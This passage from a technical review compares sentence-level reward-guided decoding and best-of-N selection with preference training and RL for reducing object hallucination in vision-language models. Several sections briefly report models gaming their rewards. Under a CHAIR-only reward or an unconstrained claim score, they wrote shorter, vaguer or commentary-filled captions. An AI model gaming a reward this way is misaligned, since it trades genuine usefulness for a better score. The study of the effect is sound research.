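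$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{hal}}(y^+) - r_{\text{hal}}(y^-)\big) + \big(r_{\text{hal}}(y^+) - 1\big)^2 + r_{\text{hal}}(y^-)^2.$$

The first term is the usual logistic loss for reward models. The other two pull the scores toward 1 and 0, which makes them easier to combine with the second score. The reward model correctly ranked 82% of held-out pairs from its training datasets and 68% of pairs from a dataset it had not trained on.

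The second score, $r_{\text{rec}}$, estimates object recall without human labels. An object detector lists what is in the image, a language tool picks out the objects named in the caption, and a third model matches the two lists by meaning. The score is the number of matching words divided by the number of detected objects. The estimate is rough because, on COCO images, the detector found only 56% of the labeled objects, and 63% of its detections were correct. Naming one object in two ways can also raise the score, because the formula counts matching words rather than matched objects.

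A weight $w$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$s = w\, r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{rec}}.$$

The system then builds the answer in a loop:

1. The vision-language model samples $k$ versions of the next sentence.
2. The system attaches each version to the answer so far and scores the result.
3. It keeps the version with the highest score and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until the model ends the answer.

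Scoring only at the ends of sentences avoids penalizing a candidate for an unfinished word or phrase. If the system scores only complete answers, the procedure becomes best-of-N selection.

### Precision and recall under different weights

Mañas and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5 7B with 30 candidates per sentence. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. All figures are percentages.

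| Setting | COCO: false share of object mentions | COCO: captions with a false object | COCO: object recall | AMBER: answers with a false object | AMBER: object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05 | 48.94 | 81.30 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| $w = 1$ | 4.53 | 18.19 | 76.04 | 15.9 | 52.4 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 5.34 | 22.54 | 78.63 | 25.4 | 60.8 |
| $w = 0.25$ | 7.67 | 32.63 | 81.56 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
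| $w = 0$ | 24.20 | 73.42 | 85.23 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

With only the hallucination score ($w = 1$), false mentions on COCO fell by about 70% and recall fell by five points. The captions did not get shorter. With $w = 0.25$, recall was about the same as with greedy decoding, and the share of false mentions was half as high. A developer can therefore improve on greedy decoding without losing coverage, but among the settings of $w$, more coverage always came with more false objects on COCO.

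The best weight depends on the images and on how one counts errors. On AMBER, $w = 1$ improved both faithfulness and recall. With $w = 0.25$, 6.5% of the objects mentioned there were false, compared with 7.6% under greedy decoding, but more answers contained at least one false object because the answers mentioned more objects overall. A user can change $w$ for each request without retraining. Mañas and colleagues suggest that a person with impaired vision might want high precision, while someone generating training captions might accept more errors in return for detail.

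Optimizing a hallucination measure alone can reduce object recall much more in training than it did here. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that a reward based only on CHAIR cut object recall from 71.3% to 20.6%, because the model learned to mention fewer objects. A reward that combined precision and recall kept recall at 70.2%. MRGD can only choose among sentences that the original model writes, which probably limits how many objects its captions can leave out.

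The improvement came from the scorer, not a wider search. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable one overall, did slightly worse than greedy decoding on COCO, with a false-mention rate of 15.68% at 30 beams.

Selecting after each sentence also used samples more efficiently. With the same reward model and $w = 1$, choosing among five candidates per sentence gave fewer false mentions than choosing among 30 complete answers. This fits the calculation with six independent sentences and suggests that the benefit of combining good sentences outweighed the harm from committing to each sentence early.

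The gains were smaller on newer models that already hallucinated less. For the 2.2-billion-parameter SmolVLM-2, the share of false mentions on COCO fell from 6.06% to 4.32%. MRGD also helped a model that had already been through preference training.

The hallucination score verifies claims only indirectly. The reward model was trained on pairs in which one answer was more faithful than the other, but it doesn't split a new sentence into claims or identify which one is false. The recall score does check for individual objects in the image, but it only rewards those it finds. $r_{\text{rec}}$ doesn't penalize false objects, which is why $w = 0$ produced so many.

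### Adding RLAIF-V's data to the reward model

RLAIF-V's preference pairs come from claim scores, so training on them could indirectly bring claim checks into MRGD's reward model. Mañas and colleagues added the dataset's 83,000 pairs to the training mix. With $w = 0.5$, the share of mentions on COCO that were false rose from 5.34% to 7.83%, and recall fell from 78.6% to 77.5%. Results on AMBER also got worse. When they added RLAIF-V but removed POVID, one of the original datasets, the false share was 8.17%.

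More preference data therefore doesn't always make a better scorer. The cause could be a mismatch between RLAIF-V and MRGD's loss. The preferred answer in an RLAIF-V pair has fewer rejected claims than the other answer, but may still have several. MRGD's loss pulls that answer's score toward 1, as if it had no errors. DPO has no such fixed target because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. The size of RLAIF-V is probably not the cause, because each training batch contained roughly equal numbers of pairs from every dataset.

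The experiment doesn't show that claim scores are a poor signal for selection, because Mañas and colleagues did not rank sentences by claim scores or train a reward model on RLAIF-V's pairs alone. They also did not test self-feedback, which uses the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. Even with RLAIF-V's data included in the reward model's training set, MRGD produced about half as many false mentions as greedy decoding.

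### Intervening only at doubtful phrases

MRGD samples 30 versions of every sentence, even when the first is good. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead propose phase-wise self-reward decoding (PSRD), which checks each phrase and intervenes only if it scores badly. A "phase" is roughly a phrase between punctuation marks or conjunctions. In LLaVA 1.5 7B's captions of 500 COCO images, they found that hallucinated words were most common at the start of a phrase, when the model starts describing something new.

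The scorer is a version of CLIP, a small model that converts an image and a text into vectors and measures how similar they are. To train it, Zhang and colleagues first had LLaVA describe images, sometimes adding noise to the image or using a prompt that encouraged speculation. They then gave LLaVA the clean image and asked whether each phrase was accurate, including its objects, counts, positions and attributes. They trained CLIP to give accepted phrases a higher similarity to the image than rejected ones, weighted by LLaVA's confidence in its verdicts. Training used about 400,000 accepted phrases and 40,000 rejected ones.

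Producing these training labels is very close to claim verification, with the model as its own labeler. At inference, however, CLIP only estimates the verdict a labeler would give the new phrase. Both the labeling and the estimation introduce errors. The model's verdicts agreed with AMBER's evaluation tool on 87% of 3,407 samples. The trained scorer classified 80.5% of sentences correctly on one test and 72.0% on another, compared with 75.0% and 68.9% for the CLIP model it started from.

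The system accepts a phrase if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise it rewrites the phrase, trying up to five of the most probable first tokens. If none passes, it uses contrastive decoding. This compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a noisy copy and favors words that depend on the real one. The system strengthens this correction up to a fixed limit, and if no version passes, it falls back on the best first token.

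On AMBER, PSRD reduced the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers with a false object from 36.4% to 20.1%, while object recall fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. On Object HalBench, the share of answers with a false object fell from 46.3% to 10.1%.

Further tests on AMBER help to explain the gain:

- When the intervention began at a random point in the first half of the phrase, 33.6% of answers still had a false object. Timing therefore matters, as the analysis of hallucinated words suggested.
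- When the system could use only the most probable first token, at least 8.3% of object mentions were false, compared with 7.8% for the original model and 3.9% for full PSRD. Contrastive decoding alone therefore didn't reduce hallucinations, and most of the benefit seems to come from choosing among different beginnings.
- Without contrastive decoding, only 14.7% of answers had a false object, but recall dropped to 41.7%. The correction apparently helps the model find an acceptable phrase that still mentions something.

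Coverage, measured by object recall, rose slightly for InstructBLIP and LLaVA 1.5 13B but fell from 55.8% to 45.3% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. The name "self-reward" is not quite accurate for LLaVA-NeXT. A scorer trained on that model's own verdicts gave little improvement, so Zhang and colleagues used the one trained on LLaVA 1.5's verdicts instead.

The PSRD paper's comparison with MRGD appears to contain a mistake. The AMBER figures it lists for MRGD on LLaVA 1.5 match those that Mañas and colleagues report for SmolVLM-2. With the correct figures, MRGD at $w = 1$ does better than PSRD on both measures. False objects appear in 15.9% of MRGD's answers and 20.1% of PSRD's, and recall is 52.4% for MRGD and 48.2% for PSRD. However, MRGD relies on outside preference data and 30 candidates per sentence, while PSRD needs neither.

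A fixed threshold may also become too strict as a caption goes on. *CLOSE* (2026) describes a method that asks the model about each object before mentioning it, much like checking claims directly. With the same threshold throughout, the share of real objects that the method wrongly rejected rose from 5–18% in the first fifth of the caption to 30–50% in the last. MRGD is less vulnerable to this because it compares versions of the same sentence and needs no threshold.

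Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, intervene at individual words. When several of the ten most probable next tokens name objects, an ordinary CLIP model compares the image with "a photo of" each one. CLIP's scores have more influence when the vision-language model is less certain. This reduced the share of LLaVA 1.5's captions that mention an object that isn't in the image from 20.4% to 14.3%. The method resembles a weak claim check limited to the existence of objects. It ranks the candidate words only against each other, so one will still score highest even if none of the objects is in the image. It also can't correct colors or sizes.

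### Predicting where a sentence will lead

These scorers evaluate what the model has written so far. A value model instead estimates how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. This could help in the living-room example, where both openings were true but one was more often followed by a mention of a couch.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, built such a model, VisVM. They generated captions for 9,215 COCO images and split them into pairs of consecutive sentences. The reward $r_i$ for sentence $y_i$ is its CLIP similarity to the image $I$. Training then pushes the predicted value $V$ toward

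$$V(y_i, I) \approx r_i + \gamma\, V(y_{i+1}, I),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later sentences count. Applying this repeatedly gives $r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$, so the value of a sentence includes the rewards of the sentences that usually follow it.

Suppose one opening sentence has a similarity of 0.30 and is typically followed by two sentences with similarities of 0.20 each, while another has 0.28 and is typically followed by two at 0.27. CLIP alone would choose the first opening, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are 0.64 and 0.74, so VisVM would choose the second.

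At inference, the system generates six versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of selecting captions generated by LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Monte Carlo tree search, the last method in the table, explores several possible continuations before choosing a sentence. The hallucination figures come from 500 COCO images, and all figures are percentages.

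| Method | Captions with a false object | False share of object mentions | Object recall (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4 | 5.9 | 63.9 |
| Best of 30 complete captions, chosen by GPT-4o | 27.1 | 5.2 | 65.3 |
| Sentence by sentence, CLIP similarity | 28.4 | 5.5 | 66.1 |
| Sentence by sentence, VisVM | 26.2 | 4.6 | 66.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, CLIP similarity | 25.9 | 4.7 | 67.3 |

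VisVM both reduced hallucinations and raised recall. Its lead over best-of-30 was only about five captions out of 500, although human judges preferred its captions by 60% to 30%. Part of the rise in recall may come from how VisVM adds up rewards. If similarities are positive, each added sentence increases the total, so VisVM may favor sentences that tend to lead to longer descriptions.

To isolate the effect of looking ahead, Wang and colleagues used VisVM and CLIP to each choose one sentence from the same six candidates, then had LLaVA-NeXT finish the caption by greedy decoding. False objects appeared in 30.9% of captions with VisVM's choice and 31.6% with CLIP's, a difference of three or four captions. The gap was larger when the choice was repeated at every sentence, as the table shows, but the direct evidence that VisVM predicts later hallucinations is weak.

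VisVM is further from claim verification than MRGD or PSRD because its training includes no judgments about whether a statement is true. It predicts future CLIP similarity, and CLIP similarity alone can be a poor guide to hallucinations. When Zhang and colleagues used an untrained CLIP scorer in PSRD, the share of mentions that were false rose from 7.8% to 8.7% on AMBER. When Mañas and colleagues replaced their reward model with SigLIP, a similar image-text model, that share rose from 4.53% to 7.19% on COCO at $w = 1$, and recall fell. But SigLIP was at a disadvantage because it could process only the latest sentence.

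### Selecting a whole caption first, then repairing it

Another way to avoid committing too early is to compare complete captions before working on single sentences. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre and colleagues, 2025) does this with ViMaR, which also uses a value model based on CLIP similarity. ViMaR first generates complete captions at several sampling temperatures and selects the one with the highest predicted value. It then identifies sentences that match the image poorly and objects the caption left out. It samples new sentences only for these parts and adds the ones with the highest value.

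Deria and colleagues also changed the reward to penalize sentences whose CLIP similarity $\delta$ is below a threshold $\tau$. They describe a negative penalty that grows with the shortfall, but the printed formula gives these sentences $\tau - \delta$, which is positive. With a threshold of 0.20, a sentence with a similarity of 0.05 would receive +0.15 rather than −0.15. This may be only a misprint, since the opposite sign would match the description.

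With LLaVA-NeXT 7B, 23.1% of ViMaR's captions had a false object, compared with 26.2% for VisVM, and 4.1% of its object mentions were false, compared with 4.6%. These results suggest that choosing a complete caption first works better, but the comparison may be unreliable. Deria and colleagues say they sampled images from the 2017 COCO validation set, while Wang and colleagues used the 2014 set, yet both papers report identical results for VisVM and every other baseline. The baseline results therefore probably come from the earlier paper and may be for different images. Deria and colleagues also don't report object recall for these captions, so some of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects. Human judges preferred ViMaR's captions to VisVM's in 64% of comparisons, which suggests that any loss of detail didn't bother them much. ViMaR's signal is no closer to claim verification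 than VisVM's, since both start from CLIP similarity.

Backtracking is a more direct remedy. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces REVERSE, a method in which the model learns to mark each phrase it writes as confident or doubtful. If the probability of the "doubtful" mark exceeds a threshold, the system goes back to the last confident phrase and samples again. After several failures, it goes back to the previous sentence boundary, in case the problem began earlier. If it still can't find an acceptable version, it outputs the answer with a warning.

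The marks are similar to claim-check verdicts, but the model learned them from false phrases that simple rules and GPT-4o-mini had inserted into correct answers. The tests on DetailVerifyBench showed that a checker can be much better at finding inserted errors than at finding errors that models make on their own.

The threshold in REVERSE controls the same trade-off as $w$ in MRGD. With a moderate threshold, the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's AMBER answers that mentioned a false object fell from 36.4% to 30.4%, and object recall rose from 51.0% to 52.2%. A threshold ten times stricter reduced that share to 10.2%, but recall fell to 26.9%, about half its original level.

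## Selection compared with preference training on the same signal

REVERSE trains the model and also searches at inference, so its results don't show how much each part contributes. A fair comparison of selection with preference training uses the same feedback, base model, decoding and measure for both.

The feedback matters most, because a better labeler can improve either selection or preference training. One set of labels can train both a scorer and the model itself. Alternatively, the same labeler can build the training pairs and check candidate responses at inference time. The second setup gives selection extra information, because the labeler has access to the user's own image.

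Best-of-N selection needs varied candidates, so it has to sample at a fairly high temperature, the setting that controls how random each token choice is. A trained model that writes a single answer can use greedy decoding, which often hallucinates less. A comparison of the two should measure hallucination independently of the scorer and also check coverage.

### One set of human labels used both ways

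*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) meets most of these conditions. The researchers used InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, to generate four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators marked passages as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, meaning subjective interpretation such as the mood of a street scene. These labels are close to a claim check, but they come from people rather than a labeler model.

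For selection, Gunjal and colleagues turned a copy of InstructBLIP into a reward model that sorts sentences into the three classes. It classified 71.4% of held-out sentences correctly. If $h_k$ is its estimate of the probability that sentence $k$ contains a hallucination, a description with $S$ sentences scores

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} -\log(1-h_k),$$

and the system returns the candidate with the lowest value.

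For training, they used a variant of DPO that needs no pairs. Let $r$ be the log-ratio of a marked passage's probability under the model in training and under the reference model, given the image and the preceding text. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if the passage is accurate,} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if it is inaccurate,} \end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. Training ignores passages of analysis.

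Annotators then marked new descriptions of 50 other COCO images. Truthful content is the share of words that were accurate, leaving out analysis.

| InstructBLIP | Truthful content (human rating) | Reward model's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy decoding | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Trained, greedy decoding | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Trained, sampled at temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Original, best of 16 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
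| Original, best of 64 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Original, worst of 64 | 0.53 | 1.76 |

Selection from 64 candidates did best, and training was about as good as selection from 16, but 50 images are too few to rank these methods reliably. If the truthful share varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of about 0.03, so a lead of 0.04 could easily be chance. The improvements over the original model are less likely to be due to chance.

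The reward model scored best-of-16 clearly higher than the trained model, but people rated the two almost the same. Selection picks some candidates because the reward model overrates them, so relying on its scores to compare the two methods would have been misleading.

The result also depends on decoding. A single sample from the trained model at temperature 1 was 75% truthful, well below best-of-16. But a developer who wanted one accurate description would use greedy decoding, which eliminates the gap. Gunjal and colleagues don't rate single samples from the original model at temperature 1, so it's unclear how much selection improved on an average candidate.

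Training results depended on how the loss function used the labels. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as inaccurate, truthful content fell to 0.70 with greedy decoding and 0.58 at temperature 1. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely may have led the model to keep writing after it had described everything it could describe accurately. A poor training result can therefore reflect the loss function rather than the feedback.

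The comparison was not perfectly matched, because training the reward model updated its whole language decoder, while preference training updated only the output layer and the module that connects the image to the language model. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic, which the measure of truthful content doesn't penalize. They did not apply selection to the trained model.

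Best-of-16 selection with the reward model also raised the truthful content of other models' descriptions, from 0.81 to 0.83 for LLaVA and from 0.48 to 0.71 for mPLUG-Owl. Gunjal and colleagues did not train those models on the labels, so there are no training results to compare with these gains.

### A newer comparison on Qwen3-VL

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report both uses of automatic feedback on much newer models. Their scorer is a single linear layer that reads the internal states of a frozen Qwen3-VL model, so the scorer for the 2-billion-parameter version has only 2,048 trainable parameters. They first trained it to score captions from the web above altered copies, for example with a red fence changed to blue. They then had lightweight automatic verifiers label Qwen3-VL's own candidate captions and retrained the layer on those labels.

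Best-of-16 selection with the retrained scorer lowered CHAIR$_s$ by 5.1 points relative to the base models. One round of DPO on pairs of the model's own answers lowered it by 3 to 6 points, and Li and colleagues report that the training did not make the model worse at answering questions. The two methods did about equally well on CHAIR$_s$, but that metric doesn't measure whether either one reduced coverage.

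The retrained scorer improved selection even though it did worse than its predecessor on every standard reward-model benchmark. Training the scorer on a model's own mistakes seems to have mattered more than general accuracy for choosing among that model's answers.

### RLAIF-V's feedback on other models

Yu and colleagues ran two experiments with RLAIF-V that together come close to this comparison. In one, they used DPO to train four other models, two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and two versions of MiniCPM-V, on the preference pairs from the first training round of their 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM. OmniLMM had written all the answers in these pairs and judged their claims. Hallucinations fell in the other models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. In the other experiment, described earlier, they ranked answers from an unchanged LLaVA 1.5 7B by the 12B model's implicit reward,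 which also reduced hallucinations.

Both experiments include LLaVA 1.5 7B and Object HalBench, but they differ in most other ways. The training pairs came from one round with 4,000 instructions, while the implicit reward came from a model trained for four such rounds. The pairs ranked OmniLMM's answers by claim score, whereas selection used the implicit reward to rank LLaVA's own answers. The results are reported only in charts, which plot different quantities and give no exact values. They show that preference training and selection can both help LLaVA, but not which helps more. A closer comparison would rank LLaVA's answers using the 12B model from the end of the first round.

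Feedback probably transfers best between models that make similar mistakes. Yu and colleagues compared models' average ratings on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. LLaVA 1.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.81 with OmniLMM's, but slightly negatively with those of Muffin and LLaVA 1.0, which together wrote about two-thirds of the answers in the RLHF-V dataset. Eight question types give only a rough estimate, but the training results are consistent with the idea that similarity helps. LLaVA 1.5 7B mentioned a false object in 28.5% of its Object HalBench answers after training on RLHF-V's human corrections, and in 10.1% after training on its own claim-scored answers to the same prompts.

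### Results from different papers

Without a matched test, one can compare published results for LLaVA 1.5 7B, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues do in the PSRD paper. The table adds figures from the MRGD paper and shows each method's own baseline, all as percentages.

| Method | AMBER: answers with a false object, before / after | AMBER: object recall, before / after | Object HalBench: answers with a false object, before / after |
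|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (training) | 36.4 / 16.0 | 51.0 / 50.2 | 54.5 / 10.5 |
| PSRD (decoding) | 36.4 / 20.1 | 51.0 / 48.2 | 46.3 / 10.1 |
| MRGD with $w = 1$ (decoding) | 31.8 / 15.9 | 49.3 / 52.4 | not tested |

PSRD has the lowest final rate on Object HalBench, but it started from a lower baseline. In relative terms, RLAIF-V reduced the rate by 81% and PSRD by 78%. On AMBER, the reductions were 56% for RLAIF-V, 50% for MRGD and 45% for PSRD.

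The table suggests that careful decoding can bring a model without preference training into the same range as a preference-trained one. It doesn't show whether training or selection is better, because the signals differ as well. RLAIF-V learned from a much larger model's verdicts, PSRD from LLaVA 1.5's own, and MRGD from outside preference data.

In the VisVM paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues report results for two methods whose signals match more closely, since both use CLIP. One is calibrated self-rewarding (CSR), a training method that uses CLIP similarity to choose preferred and rejected answers, and the other is a sentence-by-sentence search. Both start from LLaVA 1.5 7B. The share of captions with a false object fell from 46.2% to 35.2% with CSR and to 32.2% with the search. Object recall fell from 49.7% to 44.3% with CSR but rose to 52.4% with the search. These results favor selection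 on both measures, although the two methods use CLIP in different ways and neither checks claims.

A model's own confidence can also be used for both selection and preference training. Liu and colleagues used it to choose among finished captions. *RLSF-V* describes a method that ranks a model's answers by its confidence in important words, such as nouns and verbs, and builds preference pairs from the ranking. With about 10,000 training examples, it performs competitively with methods that use human or outside AI feedback.

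### Why either method can win

Selection scores the answer that the user will receive. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is probably why it outperforms preference training, because a reward model can assess anything the model might write, while training optimizes only over the answers in the training data. It may also be easier to notice that a living room has no couch than to write about living rooms without ever guessing that there is one.

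Training has the advantage on prompts for which clean answers are rare. As calculated earlier, even a perfect selector often finds none among its candidates, while training can in principle make them common. However, *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works poorly when the preferred answers don't come from the model being trained. The ideal DPO model only reweights what the reference model already produces. In the earlier example, this multiplied the odds of a clean answer by about 22,000, which is enough to make clean answers common if they start at 1% of samples. But if people write the preferred answers in a style that the model uses once in a trillion samples, the same factor makes that style appear only about once in 45 million.

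Yu, Xu and colleagues also consider a model whose most probable next word is a hallucination. They prove that one step of training on an answer from an outside source can't narrow the gap between the hallucinated word and any correct word, except the word that the outside answer uses. They conclude that the hallucination remains dominant, but the exception weakens this conclusion because the word in the outside answer is often the one the model should learn. Training on the model's own samples avoids the problem more directly because the hallucination appears in the rejected answers.

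Another advantage of training is that the labeler can use information that isn't available at inference. Yu, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hallucinations and, when it labeled the samples, gave it the correct answer to each question, which wouldn't be available for a user's question about a new photograph.

RLAIF-V's preferred answers can still contain errors, and Yu, Xu and colleagues object that training reinforces those errors. They therefore use only pairs whose preferred answer has no detected hallucination, and they drop every prompt for which all samples hallucinate. This gives cleaner pairs but removes the hardest prompts, where training could help most.

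So far, neither choice has clearly performed better. The stricter rule was part of a method that cut LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 50.8%, while RLAIF-V cut it by 49%. The two methods use different labelers and data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rule.

### Training on selected captions

A developer can also select outputs first and then train on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues used VisVM's search to caption 9,215 COCO images, then fine-tuned the original model on the results. Deria and colleagues did the same with ViMaR and 23,240 images. This supervised fine-tuning makes the chosen captions more likely but, unlike preference training, doesn't use the rejected candidates.

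These experiments allow a fairly close comparison, because the same scorer selects either the final answer or the training data. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the original model, the original model with selection, and the fine-tuned model without selection.

| Model and selection method | Captions with a false object: original / selection / fine-tuned | MMHal-Bench: original / selection / fine-tuned |
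|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, best of 30 by GPT-4o | 32.4 / 27.1 / 30.0 | 52 / 45 / 47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, CLIP | 32.4 / 28.4 / 26.0 | 52 / 49 / 50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, VisVM | 32.4 / 26.2 / 22.6 | 52 / 39 / 44 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, ViMaR | 32.4 / 23.1 / 20.8 | 52 / 35 / 38 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, CLIP | 30.8 / 27.3 / 23.6 | 37 / 32 / 32 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, VisVM | 30.8 / 24.5 / 21.4 | 37 / 29 / 28 |

In five of the six cases, the fine-tuned model's captions had fewer false objects than those from the search that supplied its training data. Selection seems to be the cause, since fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT on its own greedy captions slightly raised the rate of false objects, to 33.2%.

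A model can, surprisingly, outdo the process it learned from, possibly because the scorer's random errors average out over thousands of captions, as the labeler's may in RLAIF-V's training. A less welcome explanation is that the fine-tuned models mention fewer objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that object recall rose with the search, but neither they nor Deria and colleagues give recall figures for the fine-tuned models.

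On MMHal-Bench, selection did better than fine-tuning in four of six cases, worse in one, and the same in one. The margins are small, at most about five of the 96 questions, but the pattern makes sense. The training data consist only of captions, so the fine-tuned model has to apply what it learned from them to the benchmark's specific questions, while selection works directly on the answers to those questions.

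Fine-tuning can also help where selection from long answers isn't possible. For example, training on VisVM's captions raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on MathVista from 38.5% to 42.3%.

VisVM and ViMaR both learn from CLIP similarity, so none of these results involve claim scores. However, the procedure does not depend on CLIP, and a developer could fine-tune in the same way on the captions with the fewest rejected claims.

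### Reinforcement learning on claim-level rewards

Reinforcement learning brings claim checks directly into training. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a group of captions for each image, scores them all, and updates the weights to make the better ones more likely. Best-of-N selection also generates and scores a group of captions, but it uses the scores to choose which caption to return instead of changing the model.

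Each caption receives three rewards:

- Precision is the share of its claims that a vision-language model verifies and that refer to something a person could point to in the image.
- Recall is the share of the claims in a reference caption, written by GPT-5-mini, that the new caption covers.
- Language quality is a language model's average rating for clarity, fluency and coherence. It counts as zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference.

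The system compares captions within each group on each reward separately before combining them. For caption $j$, the combined value is

$$A_j = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{R_{k,j} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $R_{k,j}$ is the caption's reward of type $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. Adding the rewards first would treat a precise but incomplete caption the same as a complete but inaccurate one with an equal total. When Ye and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL 3B, its result on DCScore, a measure of how correct and complete a caption's claims are, was 38.0. That is below the untrained model's 43.3 and far below the 52.0 of the full method.

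Training also improved larger models, raising DCScore from 23.0 to 36.6 for LLaVA 1.5 7B and from 46.0 to 53.4 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. DCScore resembles the precision and recall rewards, so some improvement was to be expected. But the models also did better on CaptionQA, which tests how well a caption supports answers to questions, and on CapArena, which compares whole captions.

Other tests with Qwen2.5-VL 3B show how a model can learn to exploit a claim score during training. Without limits on length, captions became 38% shorter than the untrained model's, and DCScore fell to 39.0. An upper limit alone didn't help, because the model was avoiding errors by writing less. When Ye and colleagues dropped the requirement that claims refer to something one could point to, captions grew longer but filled with commentary, and DCScore was 39.2. A caption of three stone blocks, for example, dwelt on balance,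 calm and the beauty of nature.

Best-of-N selection with the same poor score would also favor short or vague captions. But training can make captions even shorter or vaguer, as with the CHAIR-only reward described earlier, because selection can choose only from what the original model writes.

In their main results, Ye and colleagues compare BalCapRL with untrained models and other trained ones, but not with best-of-N selection on the same rewards. This comparison would be simple to run, since the training process already scores groups of captions. It would have to omit the recall reward, because a system that had GPT-5-mini's caption at inference could return that caption. Omitting it might not matter much, as training without the recall reward still reached a DCScore of 51.8. The length limits would also need a new basis, such as the candidates' median length.

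## Selection applied to a model that is already preference-trained

A developer can combine preference training with selection. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much selection still improves the model after that training.

### What it means for the gains to add up

A complete test needs four hallucination rates on the same prompts:

| | Single answer | Best of N |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $h_0$ | $h_S$ |
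| Preference-trained model | $h_T$ | $h_{TS}$ |

Selection gives a further gain after training if $h_{TS} < h_T$. Training is worth having alongside selection only if $h_{TS} < h_S$ as well. Full additivity is a much stronger condition, because the combined gain then equals the sum of the separate ones:

$$h_0 - h_{TS} = (h_0 - h_T) + (h_0 - h_S).$$

Large gains can't add up this way, since a rate can't fall below zero. Suppose training lowers the hallucination rate from 50% to 20%, and selection alone lowers it from 50% to 25%. The two gains sum to 55 points, which is more than the starting rate. A fairer standard is that selection removes the same proportion of hallucinations from the trained model as from the untrained one, so that $h_{TS}/h_T = h_S/h_0$. In the example, this gives a combined rate of 10%. A combined rate of 15% would still improve on training alone, but less than proportionally.

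*WebGPT* (2021) compares reinforcement learning, best-of-n selection, both together and neither, using the same reward model. It studies a text-only model that answers questions by browsing the web. The starting model had 175 billion parameters and was trained to imitate human demonstrations. Evaluators preferred its best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time, and preferred answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning to those ordinary answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than selection alone. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that the reward model may have been harder to exploit through selection than through reinforcement learning because it had been trained mainly on the starting model's ordinary and selected answers.

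### RLAIF-V with and without selection

Yu and colleagues report three of the four combinations for RLAIF-V. The 7-billion-parameter model is LLaVA 1.5, with the best of 32 answers selected, and the 12-billion-parameter model is OmniLMM, with the best of 16. For both, they used claim scores to build the training pairs and ranked the candidates by the trained model's own length-normalized implicit reward. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the first three rows, and higher is better in the others.

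| Measure | 7B: original / trained / trained with selection | 12B: original / trained / trained with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 54.5 / 10.5 / 6.8 | 19.4 / 4.5 / 4.5 |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 67.1 / 44.5 / 39.7 | 52.7 / 35.6 / 29.5 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 63.5 / 32.3 / 28.1 | 36.5 / 32.3 / 26.0 |
| RefoMB development split, trustworthiness | 36.9 / 47.2 / 55.7 | 44.7 / 58.1 / 62.9 |
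| RefoMB development split, overall | 16.2 / 22.5 / 24.4 | 18.5 / 28.3 / 30.3 |
| RefoMB test split, trustworthiness | 36.8 / 44.4 / 48.7 | 45.4 / 54.8 / 56.9 |
| RefoMB test split, overall | 15.5 / 18.2 / 18.8 | 16.5 / 25.9 / 25.2 |

Selection usually gave a further gain, but a smaller one than training did. On MHumanEval, for example, training removed 34% of the 7B model's hallucinated answers, and selection removed 11% of the rest. The exceptions are the 12B model's results on MMHal-Bench, where selection lowered the hallucination rate by 6.3 points, while training lowered it by only 4.2.

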